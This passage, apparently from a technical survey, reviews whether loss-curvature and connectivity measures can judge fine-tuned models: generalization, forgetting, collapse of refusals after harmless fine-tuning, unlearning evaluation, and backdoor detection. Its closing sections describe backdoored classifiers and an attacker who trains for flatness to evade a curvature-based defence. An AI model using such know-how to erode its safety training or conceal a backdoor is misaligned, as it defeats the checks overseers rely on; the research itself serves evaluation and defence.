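Earlier studies found that sharpness tracked test error in small convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered three reasons why their results might differ: they had used transformers, much larger datasets, and models further from a minimum. To check, they trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and kept only those that fitted their training images almost perfectly.

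Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharper models tended to have higher test error. This relationship did not hold across augmentation settings. In the main comparison, the rank correlation (τ) between sharpness and test error over all the convolutional networks was 0.30 with logit normalization and −0.36 without it. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68, and some models had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness.

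They also trained 200 of the simple linear models described earlier, in which each effective weight is a product of two numbers. The true solution had few nonzero weights, and a version of adaptive sharpness that favours such solutions had a τ of about 0.8 with test loss. Another version of sharpness could rank the same models in nearly the opposite order. Choosing the right version required knowing what the true solution looked like, which an evaluator of a real model doesn't know.

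The evidence as of 2023 counts strongly against using sharpness to rank fine-tuned classifiers by how well they generalize. It is less informative about current language models, which are far larger and write long answers instead of choosing a label.

### Sharpness of single layers

One reply is that the sharpness of a whole model hides what happens in individual layers. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) studied nine fine-tuned CLIP models, mixing the weights of each with those of the base model in varying proportions. For some of them, a mixture scored higher on ImageNet-A than the base model, while for others every mixture scored lower.

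The sharpness of the whole model didn't predict which mixtures would do well. Sharpness was then measured by perturbing one layer at a time. In the two successful cases plotted, accuracy peaked at a mixture where at least one layer had almost zero sharpness, then fell. The two failed cases plotted also had at least one layer with almost zero sharpness. Randomly setting about half the weights in such layers to zero before mixing prevented collapse in two failing models.

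The evidence for the link to particular layers is thin. CLIP has many layers, so at least one may have near-zero sharpness at almost any mixture. A stronger test would count how often this happens at mixtures where accuracy is still rising, and also remove weights from layers that aren't flat.

A sharpness reading near zero is also ambiguous. Abdollahpoorrostam computes average-case sharpness on ImageNet-A, where the weights aren't necessarily at a minimum, so positive and negative curvature may cancel. Even if the finding holds, it doesn't support the flat-minimum hypothesis, because here the flat layers are a sign of trouble.

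The method also has limited practical value for an evaluator, because it requires labelled examples from the shifted data. Anyone who has those can measure the model's accuracy on them directly.

### Training a model to be flatter

Another reply is that some training methods seek flat minima. The best known is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for a small weight change that raises the loss and then trains the model to do well despite it. Chopra and colleagues use a related idea in GRACE, their method for fine-tuning CLIP with LoRA adapters. GRACE gives sharper layers more complex perturbations and adds a penalty to keep the model's internal representation of an image stable when the weights or the pixels change.

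They tested these components separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "other data" column averages results on shifted ImageNet images and on unrelated image datasets, and the last column covers images chosen or altered to fool classifiers.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet | Other data | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 72.8 | 55.0 | 8.2 |
| With stable representations | 72.0 | 56.5 | 8.6 |
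| With flattening, not adapted to each layer | 71.0 | 53.0 | 17.2 |
| With flattening, adapted to each layer | 72.5 | 54.0 | 22.2 |
| GRACE (both components) | 74.2 | 57.0 | 22.4 |

Flattening alone lowered accuracy on other data. The representation penalty raised it, and adding flattening to that penalty raised it by another half point. Flattening came with a large gain on adversarial images, but the flattening step also trains the model on images altered to fool it, so the gain may come from that training and not from lower curvature.

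The average for other data also combines two opposite results. GRACE's largest Hessian eigenvalue was less than half that of the ordinary fine-tuned model, yet GRACE scored lower on the three shifted ImageNet sets, with 54.4 per cent against 56.0. It scored higher on eight unrelated datasets, with 59.6 per cent against 57.2.

Chopra and colleagues give eigenvalues for two more methods. TeCoA, which trains on adversarial images, produced a model almost as flat as GRACE's, but it scored only 37.2 per cent on the shifted sets. WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the base model's, produced a model almost as sharp as ordinary fine-tuning did, and it scored 56.1 per cent. Across the four models, τ between the largest eigenvalue and error on the shifted sets is −0.33. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these don't support the hypothesis.

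A flatness-seeking method could improve generalization even if sharpness were a poor measure of it, because the method changes other things about the model, and any of them could cause the improvement. Suppose three ordinary models have sharpness values of 40, 60 and 80 and test errors of 20, 19 and 18 per cent. A new training method halves each model's sharpness and cuts its error by three points. Every model is now flatter and better, but the flattest model in each group still has the highest error, so an evaluator who used sharpness to choose among models trained in the same way would pick the worst one.

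Andriushchenko and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models without SAM and with SAM at two strengths, but sharpness still failed to rank all the models correctly by how well they generalized. To validate sharpness as a measurement, researchers would need to show that it predicts which models generalize better when they didn't choose the models' training to change sharpness.

### Linear connectivity between fine-tuned models

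Linear connectivity compares two models, whereas the previous measures each describe the loss around a single model. An evaluator computes the loss at points along the straight line between the two models' weights. The models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the whole line.

The usual measure is the barrier height, the largest amount by which the loss along the path between the two models exceeds a linear interpolation of their own losses. If the two models have losses of 0.4 and 0.6, the interpolated loss at the midpoint is 0.5, so an actual loss of 0.8 there exceeds it by 0.3.

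*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant called the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The endpoints have no barrier between them, because the loss never exceeds 0.6. But the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5 between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

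They measured this gap between all pairs of 100 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, the pool from which Andriushchenko and colleagues drew their 50. They used ordinary MNLI examples, with none from HANS, and clustered together models with small gaps between them. This produced two clusters, one of 12 models and one of 88.

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
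| Accuracy on HANS lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Models in the smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but this made them more likely to rely on the constituent shortcut. The two clusters therefore generalize in different ways, and neither is better on every test.

Juneja and colleagues also measured the models' sharpness, which predicted accuracy on lexical overlap much less well than the clusters did. Both measurements used the same models, so the result compares a local measure with a more global one fairly directly. It also suggests why average-case sharpness had a negative τ with error on lexical overlap but a weakly positive one with error on the constituent category. Sharpness may have reflected, unreliably, which shortcut a model used.

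The clusters persisted as fine-tuning continued. In a second set of 100 BERT models, trained to recognize duplicate questions, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further in. An evaluator might therefore be able to tell early in a run which shortcut the finished model will use. For MNLI, gaps measured on the training examples also predicted accuracy on lexical overlap, so the method doesn't need held-out data.

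### How far the clusters can be trusted

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The duplicate-question models also formed two clusters, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.436 and 0.424 on a test with rearranged words. But the gap between the clusters, relative to the spread within the larger cluster, was even wider on ordinary questions, so the clusters may reflect general quality more than a particular shortcut. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models was separate from the rest. It did best on sentences from new sources, but a single model is weak evidence.

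RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies showed no clear clusters on MNLI, although the barriers between them were about as high as those between BERT's. Barriers alone therefore don't show that models fall into distinct groups.

The plain distance between two models' weights also produced strong clusters that predicted HANS accuracy. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that distance, rather than the barrier, may be what matters most. Distance also takes far less compute to measure. Each full barrier comparison of 100 models covered 4,950 pairs and took them 114 GPU-hours.

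They call the clusters separate basins, but higher loss separates the clusters only along straight lines. They easily found curved paths of nearly constant loss between models from different clusters. If a basin is any connected region of low loss, as defined earlier, the two clusters can belong to the same one. Models along the curved path they plot did badly on lexical overlap, even though the model at one end did well. Low loss on MNLI therefore doesn't determine how a model generalizes, even within one connected region.

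An evaluator with 20 sibling runs would have only 190 pairs to compare. If the runs formed clusters, testing a few members of each on diagnostic examples like those in HANS would show whether the clusters behave differently. These tests are still necessary because a loss barrier between two models shows only that they differ, not which shortcuts they use.

### What a barrier says about mechanisms

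Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define two models as mechanistically similar if they ignore the same changes to the input. For example, an image classifier that ignores changes to the background is not mechanistically similar to one that depends on the background. They conjecture that if two models fit the same data but aren't linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries in the architecture, they must use different mechanisms.

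The allowance for symmetries is essential because two models that compute the same function can still have a loss barrier between them. In the earlier two-weight network, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function and both have zero loss, but the loss at their midpoint, (0, 0), is ½.

If the conjecture is right, a barrier between two models is evidence that they differ, but the absence of one isn't evidence that they are alike, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ both equal y in every training example. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, as does every point on the line between them, so there is no barrier between them. But the first model uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂, so their predictions will differ whenever the two inputs do.

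They show that the conjecture holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. For larger networks, their evidence comes from images with an artificial clue to the correct label. In one dataset, the clue is a small box whose position depends on the label, so a classifier can ignore the rest of the image. They trained classifiers on these images and then fine-tuned them on images without boxes.

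After fine-tuning at a high learning rate, a barrier separated the original and fine-tuned classifiers, and the fine-tuned one ignored the box. At lower rates, the two usually stayed linearly connected, and the fine-tuned classifier still relied on the box.

Ordinary tests can miss a fine-tuned classifier's reliance on a misleading cue. In one experiment, 90 per cent of the original training images had a box that indicated the label. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier at a low learning rate on 2,500 clean images, after which it classified 64.7 per cent of clean test images correctly. When they added boxes at random positions, accuracy fell to 15.3 per cent. When they swapped the picture but kept the box, the classifier gave the box's label 90.7 per cent of the time.

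They also designed a fine-tuning method to create a barrier between the new classifier and the old one. In the same setting, the new classifier scored 67.9 per cent on clean images and 68.1 per cent with random boxes, so the boxes no longer had much effect on accuracy. But the method also penalizes differences between the classifier's internal responses to images with and without boxes, and both parts of the method were important. The result fits the conjecture but doesn't show that crossing a barrier is enough to remove an unwanted mechanism.

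The BERT clusters are useful support because they involve text, and because nobody planted the shortcuts. But the definition of a mechanism depends on which input changes the researchers consider. Two models that respond alike to boxes and backgrounds may still respond differently to a change that nobody tested.

### Flat models that are poorly connected

Local and global measures can give conflicting assessments of the same models. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021), Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained thousands of networks from scratch, varying their size, training data and amount of training noise. They measured local curvature using the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace. To measure connectivity, a global property, they trained a curved path between two models to keep the loss along it low, then checked whether a barrier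 remained.

In their main experiment, on image classifiers of different widths trained with different batch sizes, the results fell into four groups.

| | Barrier between models | No barrier between models |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp** | High training loss | High training loss |
| **Flat** | Low training loss, lower test accuracy | Low training loss, highest test accuracy |

Some flat models without barriers had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues as flat models with barriers, but higher test accuracy. Curvature mostly separated models that fitted their training data from those that didn't. Test accuracy improved clearly only when the barriers disappeared. Yang and colleagues also found that training on randomly mislabelled data could produce models that were very flat but generalized badly. They suggest that earlier researchers may have found a link between flatness and generalization because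 they mostly studied reasonably good models trained on reasonably good data.

Their results don't transfer directly to fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from the same base start from the same weights, apart from any new layers, so low-loss paths between them are probably easier to find. For example, curved paths joined the BERT models from different clusters without a barrier, so a test based on curved paths would have treated them as well connected and missed the difference in their shortcuts. Straight lines may therefore be the more sensitive test for fine-tuned models, provided the evaluator has sibling runs to compare.

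## Judging forgetting and the durability of fine-tuned behaviour

Developers often train a fine-tuned model again, and the new training can damage what it learned before. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite an example in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an earlier version of the study of Qwen2.5-7B discussed above. One pass through Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting, and some use curvature to explain or predict it.

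### Damage from another task's update

Let L_old be the loss on the behaviour the developer wants to keep, and Δ the weight change that the new training makes. The change in the old loss is approximately

g_oldᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH_oldΔ

where g_old and H_old are the gradient and Hessian of the old loss. The first-order term is zero if the old loss is at a minimum or if its gradient is perpendicular to the update, and only curvature then causes damage. If the old loss has a curvature of 40 along the update and the weights move by 0.05, the loss rises by ½ × 40 × 0.05², or 0.05. Moving twice as far raises it by 0.2.

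If the old loss initially slopes downward along the update, it takes a larger step to raise it. If the old loss also falls at an initial rate of 0.5, a step of 0.01 lowers it by 0.003, a step of 0.025 leaves it unchanged, and a step of 0.05 raises it by 0.025.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests the quadratic prediction on models fine-tuned on code, using each run's actual weight change. The prediction was usually higher than the pre-training loss measured after fine-tuning. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was low or pre-training had been short, and increasingly too high with higher learning rates or longer pre-training. The paper concludes that lowering the curvature term lowers an approximate upper limit on forgetting. However, ranking models by a loose limit can put them in the wrong order. For example, one model might have a predicted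 loss rise of 0.4 and a real rise of 0.3, while another has a predicted rise of 0.6 and a real rise of 0.2.

### Relative critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement that doesn't require computing the Hessian. Their measure, relative critical sharpness, is two divided by the smallest learning rate at which an update computed from the new loss raises the old loss. In the example with a slope, the old loss starts to rise at a learning rate of 0.025, so the relative critical sharpness is 80, twice the curvature.

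The experiments described earlier, on mixtures of web text and maths, measured this quantity. The curves for the different tasks crossed at about 70 per cent web text, where no single task requires a much lower learning rate than the others.

To check whether this predicts real forgetting, they trained OLMo-2 7B on a billion tokens with various data mixtures and learning rates. They treated the model as staying in the pre-trained basin if the learning rate was below the critical value for the pre-training loss. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were usually highest outside the basin, with little web text and a high learning rate, while scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, were best preserved inside it. The best compromise was a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 60 per cent web text, close to the 70 per cent that the sharpness curves suggested.

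The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one model and two benchmarks. The critical learning rate also applies only to the first step. In the example, the old loss is lowest at a distance of 0.0125, and any further step in the same direction raises it. Many steps at a learning rate below the critical value can therefore still take the model out of the basin.

Kalra and colleagues also applied the method to the mixture from OLMo-2's second training stage. It suggested 60 per cent web text, and the developers had used about 50 per cent. This is weaker support, because nobody has shown that 50 per cent was the best choice.

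### Reversion on pre-training data

Safety training comes late in a model's training, so further training might erase it. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines this kind of erasure in Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of fine-tuning data (the "concentration"), then trained it on pre-training data again (the "reversion phase"). At each step of the reversion phase, they split the change in fine-tuning loss into first- and second-order terms.

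For example, if a reversion step has a length of 0.01 and the fine-tuning loss has a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 10 along it, the slope adds 0.001 to the loss and the curvature adds 0.0005. If the curvature were 100, it would add 0.005 and account for five-sixths of the total increase.

As the concentration rose, the curvature term became more important and the curvature along the reversion update grew steadily. The second result is stronger evidence, because a more concentrated fine-tune may fit its data more closely and so have a smaller slope, which would make the curvature term more important even if the curvature stayed the same. Pre-training data can therefore erase a fine-tuned behaviour even when the two losses' gradients don't conflict, which may be part of why mixing in such data during fine-tuning makes the behaviour last longer. The study measures curvature in the direction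 that matters for its claim, which is a considerable strength. Its main weakness is that its model is a hundred times smaller than OLMo-2 7B.

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, emphasize training history instead. They hypothesize that early training sets a persistent direction and that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to move a model back along it. Both explanations could be right, because history could determine the direction of the update while curvature determines how much moving that way damages the fine-tuned behaviour. Further fine-tuning copies of the same fine-tuned model on several unrelated datasets could help separate the two. If the updates all pointed the same way, that would favour a persistent direction. Curvature would be the better explanation if the updates pointed in different directions and the damage tracked the curvature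 along each.

### The alignment-instability argument

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Earlier work suggests that safety depends on a small part of weight space, which a random update would barely affect. If safety depends on 100 directions in a model with a billion weights, then on average only one ten-millionth of a random update's squared length lies in those directions.

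Springer and colleagues argue that an update can begin by avoiding these directions and then bend towards them. Their argument has three conditions.

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** almost all the curvature of the loss on safe answers lies in a few directions.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in those directions at the start.
- **Curvature coupling:** the fine-tuning Hessian H turns the gradient towards them, so the product Hg has a substantial component there.

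They model training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After a short time t, the weights have moved by about −tg + ½t²Hg. The term −tg contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, so the displacement there grows as t². The loss on safe answers grows as the square of that displacement, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the increase in loss by 16.

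A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Let both weights start at zero, with a fine-tuning loss of a + ab and a safety loss of 50b². The fine-tuning gradient is initially (1, 0), so training at first lowers only a. But the slope along b equals a, so once a is negative, training raises b. When a reaches −t, b is about ½t². Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore raises b from about 0.005 to 0.02 and the safety loss from about 0.00125 to 0.02, a 16-fold increase.

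If the gradient has a component in the sensitive directions from the start, the displacement in those directions grows as t and the damage as t², so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by only four. Even a small initial overlap dominates the damage in the first moments of training. The fourth-power law can therefore hold only after the overlap's effect becomes negligible and before higher-order terms dominate.

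Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions. The mathematics supports the fourth power, although their formal result multiplies by the curvature of the sensitive directions twice. But the conclusion depends mostly on the conditions. If Hg were a random vector, it would miss the sensitive directions for the same reason that a random gradient does. The argument therefore explains why the update enters those directions by assuming that Hg points into them, and only measurements on real models can show why it does.

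They also use the law to explain sudden safety failures, including a reported sharp drop in refusals within five training steps. The law doesn't naturally fit such an early drop, because t⁴ grows more slowly than t² at first. Direct overlap seems to explain it at least as well.

### Which conditions have evidence

The main experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* test low-rank sensitivity and a measure of overlap. To test low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix, and built a Fisher matrix from them. Its eigenvalues fell steeply, as their argument requires. However, if each answer supplies one gradient, the Fisher matrix can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of the drop is due to the number of answers sampled.

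For the overlap measure, the researchers fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. Another model graded their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average grades for five of the datasets and for the models without fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, all weights |
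|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School maths | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, selected by gradient | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA didn't.

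The overlap score is ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the compressed weight change and F is the compressed Fisher matrix. Without the compression, this would be twice the quadratic prediction of the damage. With full fine-tuning, bad advice and openly harmful data had clearly higher scores than ordinary data, but the selected Alpaca examples did great damage without a clearly higher score. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

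This is reasonable evidence that damage is greater when the weights move along directions of high curvature for safe answers. It isn't evidence of coupling, since the update's gradient could have pointed along those directions from the start. Springer and colleagues found that coupling required too much computation to calculate. The score is also less useful for prediction than they suggest, because calculating it requires the finished weight change. An evaluator who has that also has the fine-tuned model and can test its refusals.

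An evaluator could test the fourth-power law with less compute by fine-tuning with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, saving many early checkpoints, and measuring the loss on safe answers at each. The rise in loss should grow 16-fold each time the number of steps doubles if coupling causes the damage, and fourfold if direct overlap does.

### Preserved loss geometry on harmful content

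Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly contrary finding in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They compared six models' losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses. The correlation between the two sets of losses ranged from 0.77 to above 0.99 on 330 harmful instructions, and from 0.01 to 0.55 on test examples from Dolly.

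They also moved the weights of Llama-3 8B Instruct along two directions built from gradients and measured the loss at 400 points, using 32 examples. At each point, they added the curvatures along the two directions. They then correlated the resulting pattern with the base model's and subtracted the absolute value of the correlation from one. The result was 1.46 per cent for harmful content and 20.37 per cent for general instructions.

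Bach and colleagues infer that fine-tuning leaves a model's safety mechanisms largely intact and moves them to less influential parts of weight space. Their measurements don't establish this, because changes in level and scale don't affect a correlation. If a model's losses on three harmful texts fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 2, 2.5 and 3, the correlation is 1, although the model has become far more likely to write all three. The curvature comparison also discards the sign of the correlation, so a surface that had turned upside down would count as unchanged. The measurements also cover only two directions in an 8-billion-dimensional space.

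Their method for restoring refusals offers more practical support. It multiplies the gradient of the harmful-text loss by an approximate inverse of the useful-task Hessian, which raises the loss on harmful text while limiting the increase in loss on useful tasks. Suppose the harmful-text gradient is (1, 1) and the useful-task loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 along the two weights. A step proportional to (0.01, 1) can raise the harmful-text loss by 0.101 while raising the useful-task loss by about 0.005. A step along the plain gradient that raised the harmful-text loss by the same amount would raise the useful-task loss by about 0.13.

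After this treatment, 3.0 per cent of Llama-3.1 8B's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 8.1 per cent for the best rival method. Refusals are therefore fairly easy to restore. But the method uses examples of harmful text, so it might be teaching the model to avoid such text again rather than reviving refusal behaviour that survived. Applying the method to a comparable model that had never had safety training would help to distinguish these explanations.

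### Basins in language models

Chen and colleagues measured how benchmark scores change as a model's weights move a finite distance, instead of measuring second derivatives. They moved the weights of three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in random directions. The score for general knowledge held up over at least as great a distance as the scores for maths, coding and refusals. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that pre-training creates a large basin for basic abilities, and that later training creates smaller basins inside it for specific abilities.

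The basin for refusals was about as large as the one for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but much smaller in Mistral. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning may damage Mistral's refusals more easily. That inference needs testing, because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random. Results also differ between the two versions of their paper for moving the weights along the direction found by ten steps of training on harmful requests. In the earlier version this destroyed every ability, while in the later one it destroyed only refusals.

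They do prove a limit that covers every direction. Suppose a model's average benchmark score is p, on a scale from 0 to 1, when every weight has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. After fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d, the average score with the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and d = σ, the guaranteed score is 0.61. For d = 2σ, it is 0.24.

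The guarantee is too weak to help with ordinary fine-tuning. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues estimate σ at 0.003. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a single early step of Adam moves each weight by about 10⁻⁵, which adds up to a distance of about 0.8 over 7 billion weights. That is more than 250 times σ, so the guaranteed score is practically zero after one step. The noise itself moves the weights a much greater distance, about 250, but in a random direction.

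### Whether these accounts conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Springer and colleagues study how much a given change in the weights lowers the probability of safe answers. Bach and colleagues study whether the loss on harmful text keeps its shape. Chen and colleagues study how far the weights can move at random before benchmark scores collapse.

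The loss can rise while its curvature stays the same. In the example with two weights, the safety loss 50b² has a curvature of 100 everywhere, so moving b from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 without changing the curvature. The quadratic argument of Springer and colleagues assumes that the curvature changes little over the distance the weights move, so preserved geometry would support that assumption. Their argument also implies that random movements do little harm, which agrees with the wide basins that Chen and colleagues found.

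One remaining disagreement is over whether fine-tuning moves the weights into the safety-relevant part of weight space. Springer and colleagues think it does, while Bach and colleagues think it mostly doesn't. An evaluator could test this by finding the directions of highest curvature for the loss on refusals and removing the fine-tuning update's component along them. If this restored refusals, and removing an equally large component along other directions didn't, that would be strong evidence for Springer and colleagues' view.

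### Judging unlearning with TRIAGE

Developers use unlearning methods to try to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make biological weapons, without retraining it from scratch. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses curvature to check whether such a method changed the model in the intended place.

They compare the model before and after unlearning on three kinds of text. For hazardous biology, the forget text covers the knowledge to remove, the adjacent text covers ordinary biology that the model should keep, and the general text comes from Wikipedia. For each kind of text, they measure two quantities for every weight in the model's main matrices.

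- **CoFi:** the average squared gradient, which is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix.
- **CHess:** the diagonal of the Hessian, which they estimate with Hutchinson's method.

They treat each list of values as a vector and report how far it moved as a percentage of its original length. If a model had two weights and their curvatures changed from (4, 3) to (4, 0), the CHess shift would be 3/5, or 60 per cent.

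Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 unlearning methods on up to four language models and three benchmarks, and sorted the results into four classes using CoFi alone. The table shows one example of each class, for hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B. Its columns show the percentage shifts on forget, adjacent and general text.

| Method | Class | CoFi shifts | CHess shifts |
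|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | Almost no change | 0.03, 0.03, 0.21 | 22.3, 23.0, 26.7 |
| RMU | Partly confined to the target | 7.05, 6.04, 0.24 | 51.7, 43.7, 26.7 |
| DPO | At least as much change in adjacent text | 7.60, 17.82, 0.22 | 55.8, 71.2, 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent | Widespread damage | 4.17, 6.86, 15.26 | 56.0, 59.9, 63.4 |

The adjacent text is a valuable control because comparing only forget and general text would make DPO look well targeted. RMU was the only one of the 12 methods that changed the target more than the adjacent text in this model, and even that result is fragile. In the main results for biology alone, its CoFi shifts were 5.98 per cent on forget text and 6.03 per cent on adjacent text. A method's class can also change with the model. RMU had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, but in Zephyr-7B it changed adjacent text at least as much as its target.

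CHess is much noisier than CoFi. ATU barely changed the model, yet its CHess shifts were above 20 per cent. The most likely cause is estimation error, because four random vectors per batch give only a rough estimate of millions of separate curvatures. In a sensitivity check in the paper's appendix, ATU's shift on biology forget text was about 11 per cent, roughly half the value in the main results, although the stated sample size and number of vectors were the same. The finite-difference step also moves every weight by 0.001 at once, about 5 per cent of a weight of 0.02, so CHess averages curvature over a sizeable distance.

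For changes larger than this noise, CHess mostly repeats what CoFi already shows. Nine of the 12 methods changed Llama-3.1-8B appreciably. For seven of them, CHess and CoFi agree on which changed more, forget or adjacent text. For the other two, the CoFi shifts on the two texts differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little for a disagreement to matter much.

Neither measurement replaces a test of behaviour. After DPO, accuracy fell by 9.3 per cent on questions about the forgotten subjects and by 6.6 per cent on adjacent ones, which makes DPO look slightly selective, although its CoFi shifts suggest the opposite. Across all 12 methods, the difference in CoFi between forget and adjacent text barely correlated with the corresponding difference in accuracy (−0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that CoFi may detect internal changes that don't immediately affect behaviour, or that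 the questions may miss real damage.

They also tested whether the forgotten knowledge would come back, by fine-tuning each altered model on 50 documents of forget text. The RMU model's accuracy on the forgotten subjects rose by 27 percentage points, while the models that unlearning had hardly changed gained less than one point. Among the eight models that unlearning hadn't broken, the CoFi shift on forget text correlated at 0.76 with the accuracy regained. The correlation for CHess was similar, at 0.72, but Ataee and Triantafillou don't claim that CHess is predictive.

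Three of the eight models probably account for much of these correlations, because they had lost almost no accuracy and so had almost none to regain. The amount of accuracy lost in unlearning is a simpler predictor and might therefore work equally well. To show that curvature adds information, researchers would need to find that CHess improves predictions of regained accuracy already based on both the accuracy lost and the CoFi shift.

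## Searching for backdoors and hidden misalignment

An evaluator looking for a backdoor usually has one suspect model, which passes ordinary tests, and no example of the trigger. The evaluator hopes that the concealed behaviour still changes the loss curvature on ordinary inputs, because the same weights encode both the concealed and the ordinary behaviour.

Researchers have proposed several such traces. Fitting both ordinary and poisoned examples might leave the model at a sharper point in the loss landscape. A hidden mechanism might instead occupy directions in which the loss on ordinary inputs is flat, because changes in other directions would damage ordinary performance. Hidden behaviour might also be fragile, so that noise in the weights disrupts it before ordinary behaviour. An unusually flat model could therefore be evidence for or against a backdoor, depending on which idea is right.

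### Sharper image models, flatter text models

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, found that backdoored image classifiers were sharper than benign ones. For their main comparison, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, one of them backdoored with a poison rate of 10 per cent. Poisoned images carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. They then measured the Hessian at the final weights, using only clean training images.

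Some of the same researchers tracked the largest eigenvalue during training in a follow-up paper, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024). The gap between benign and backdoored models became clear after about 100 passes through the data. The eigenvalues for the four attacks that appear in both papers' tables are identical, so they count as one set of measurements.

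The follow-up also includes a theorem that gives backdoored models a higher upper bound on curvature. The bound covers every setting of the weights, but it doesn't show that curvature is higher at the weights where training ended.

The curvature was measured only on clean images, so any extra sharpness must come from how poisoning changed the model's fit to those images. Poisoning may have lowered the model's confidence on them, which raises the curvature of the loss without any hidden mechanism. An attacker who poisoned far fewer images might not cause this extra sharpness.

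Karim and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on a small set of clean images. The table gives their results for BadNets, an attack that stamps a fixed pattern on the image.

| Treatment | Largest eigenvalue | Triggered images given the attacker's label | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 100% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 4.42 | 4.9% | 85.9% |
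| Fine-tune the last layer, ordinary gradient descent | 556.1 | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tune the last layer, their method | 2.79 | 1.9% | 88.3% |

The sharpness and the backdoor disappeared together, as the hypothesis predicts. But the table doesn't include a benign model that received the same fine-tuning, which might reduce sharpness in any model. The paper's own method changed only the last layer, so any trigger detector in the earlier layers is still there. The 200-fold drop in sharpness may therefore reflect a change in the model's confidence more than the loss of the backdoor mechanism.

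An attacker can also train for flatness. Karim and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about their defence and used its smoothness penalty while planting the backdoor. With the weakest penalty, the trigger worked on 95.9 per cent of images. With the strongest, it worked on 76.0 per cent, and accuracy on clean images had fallen by only 1.3 percentage points.

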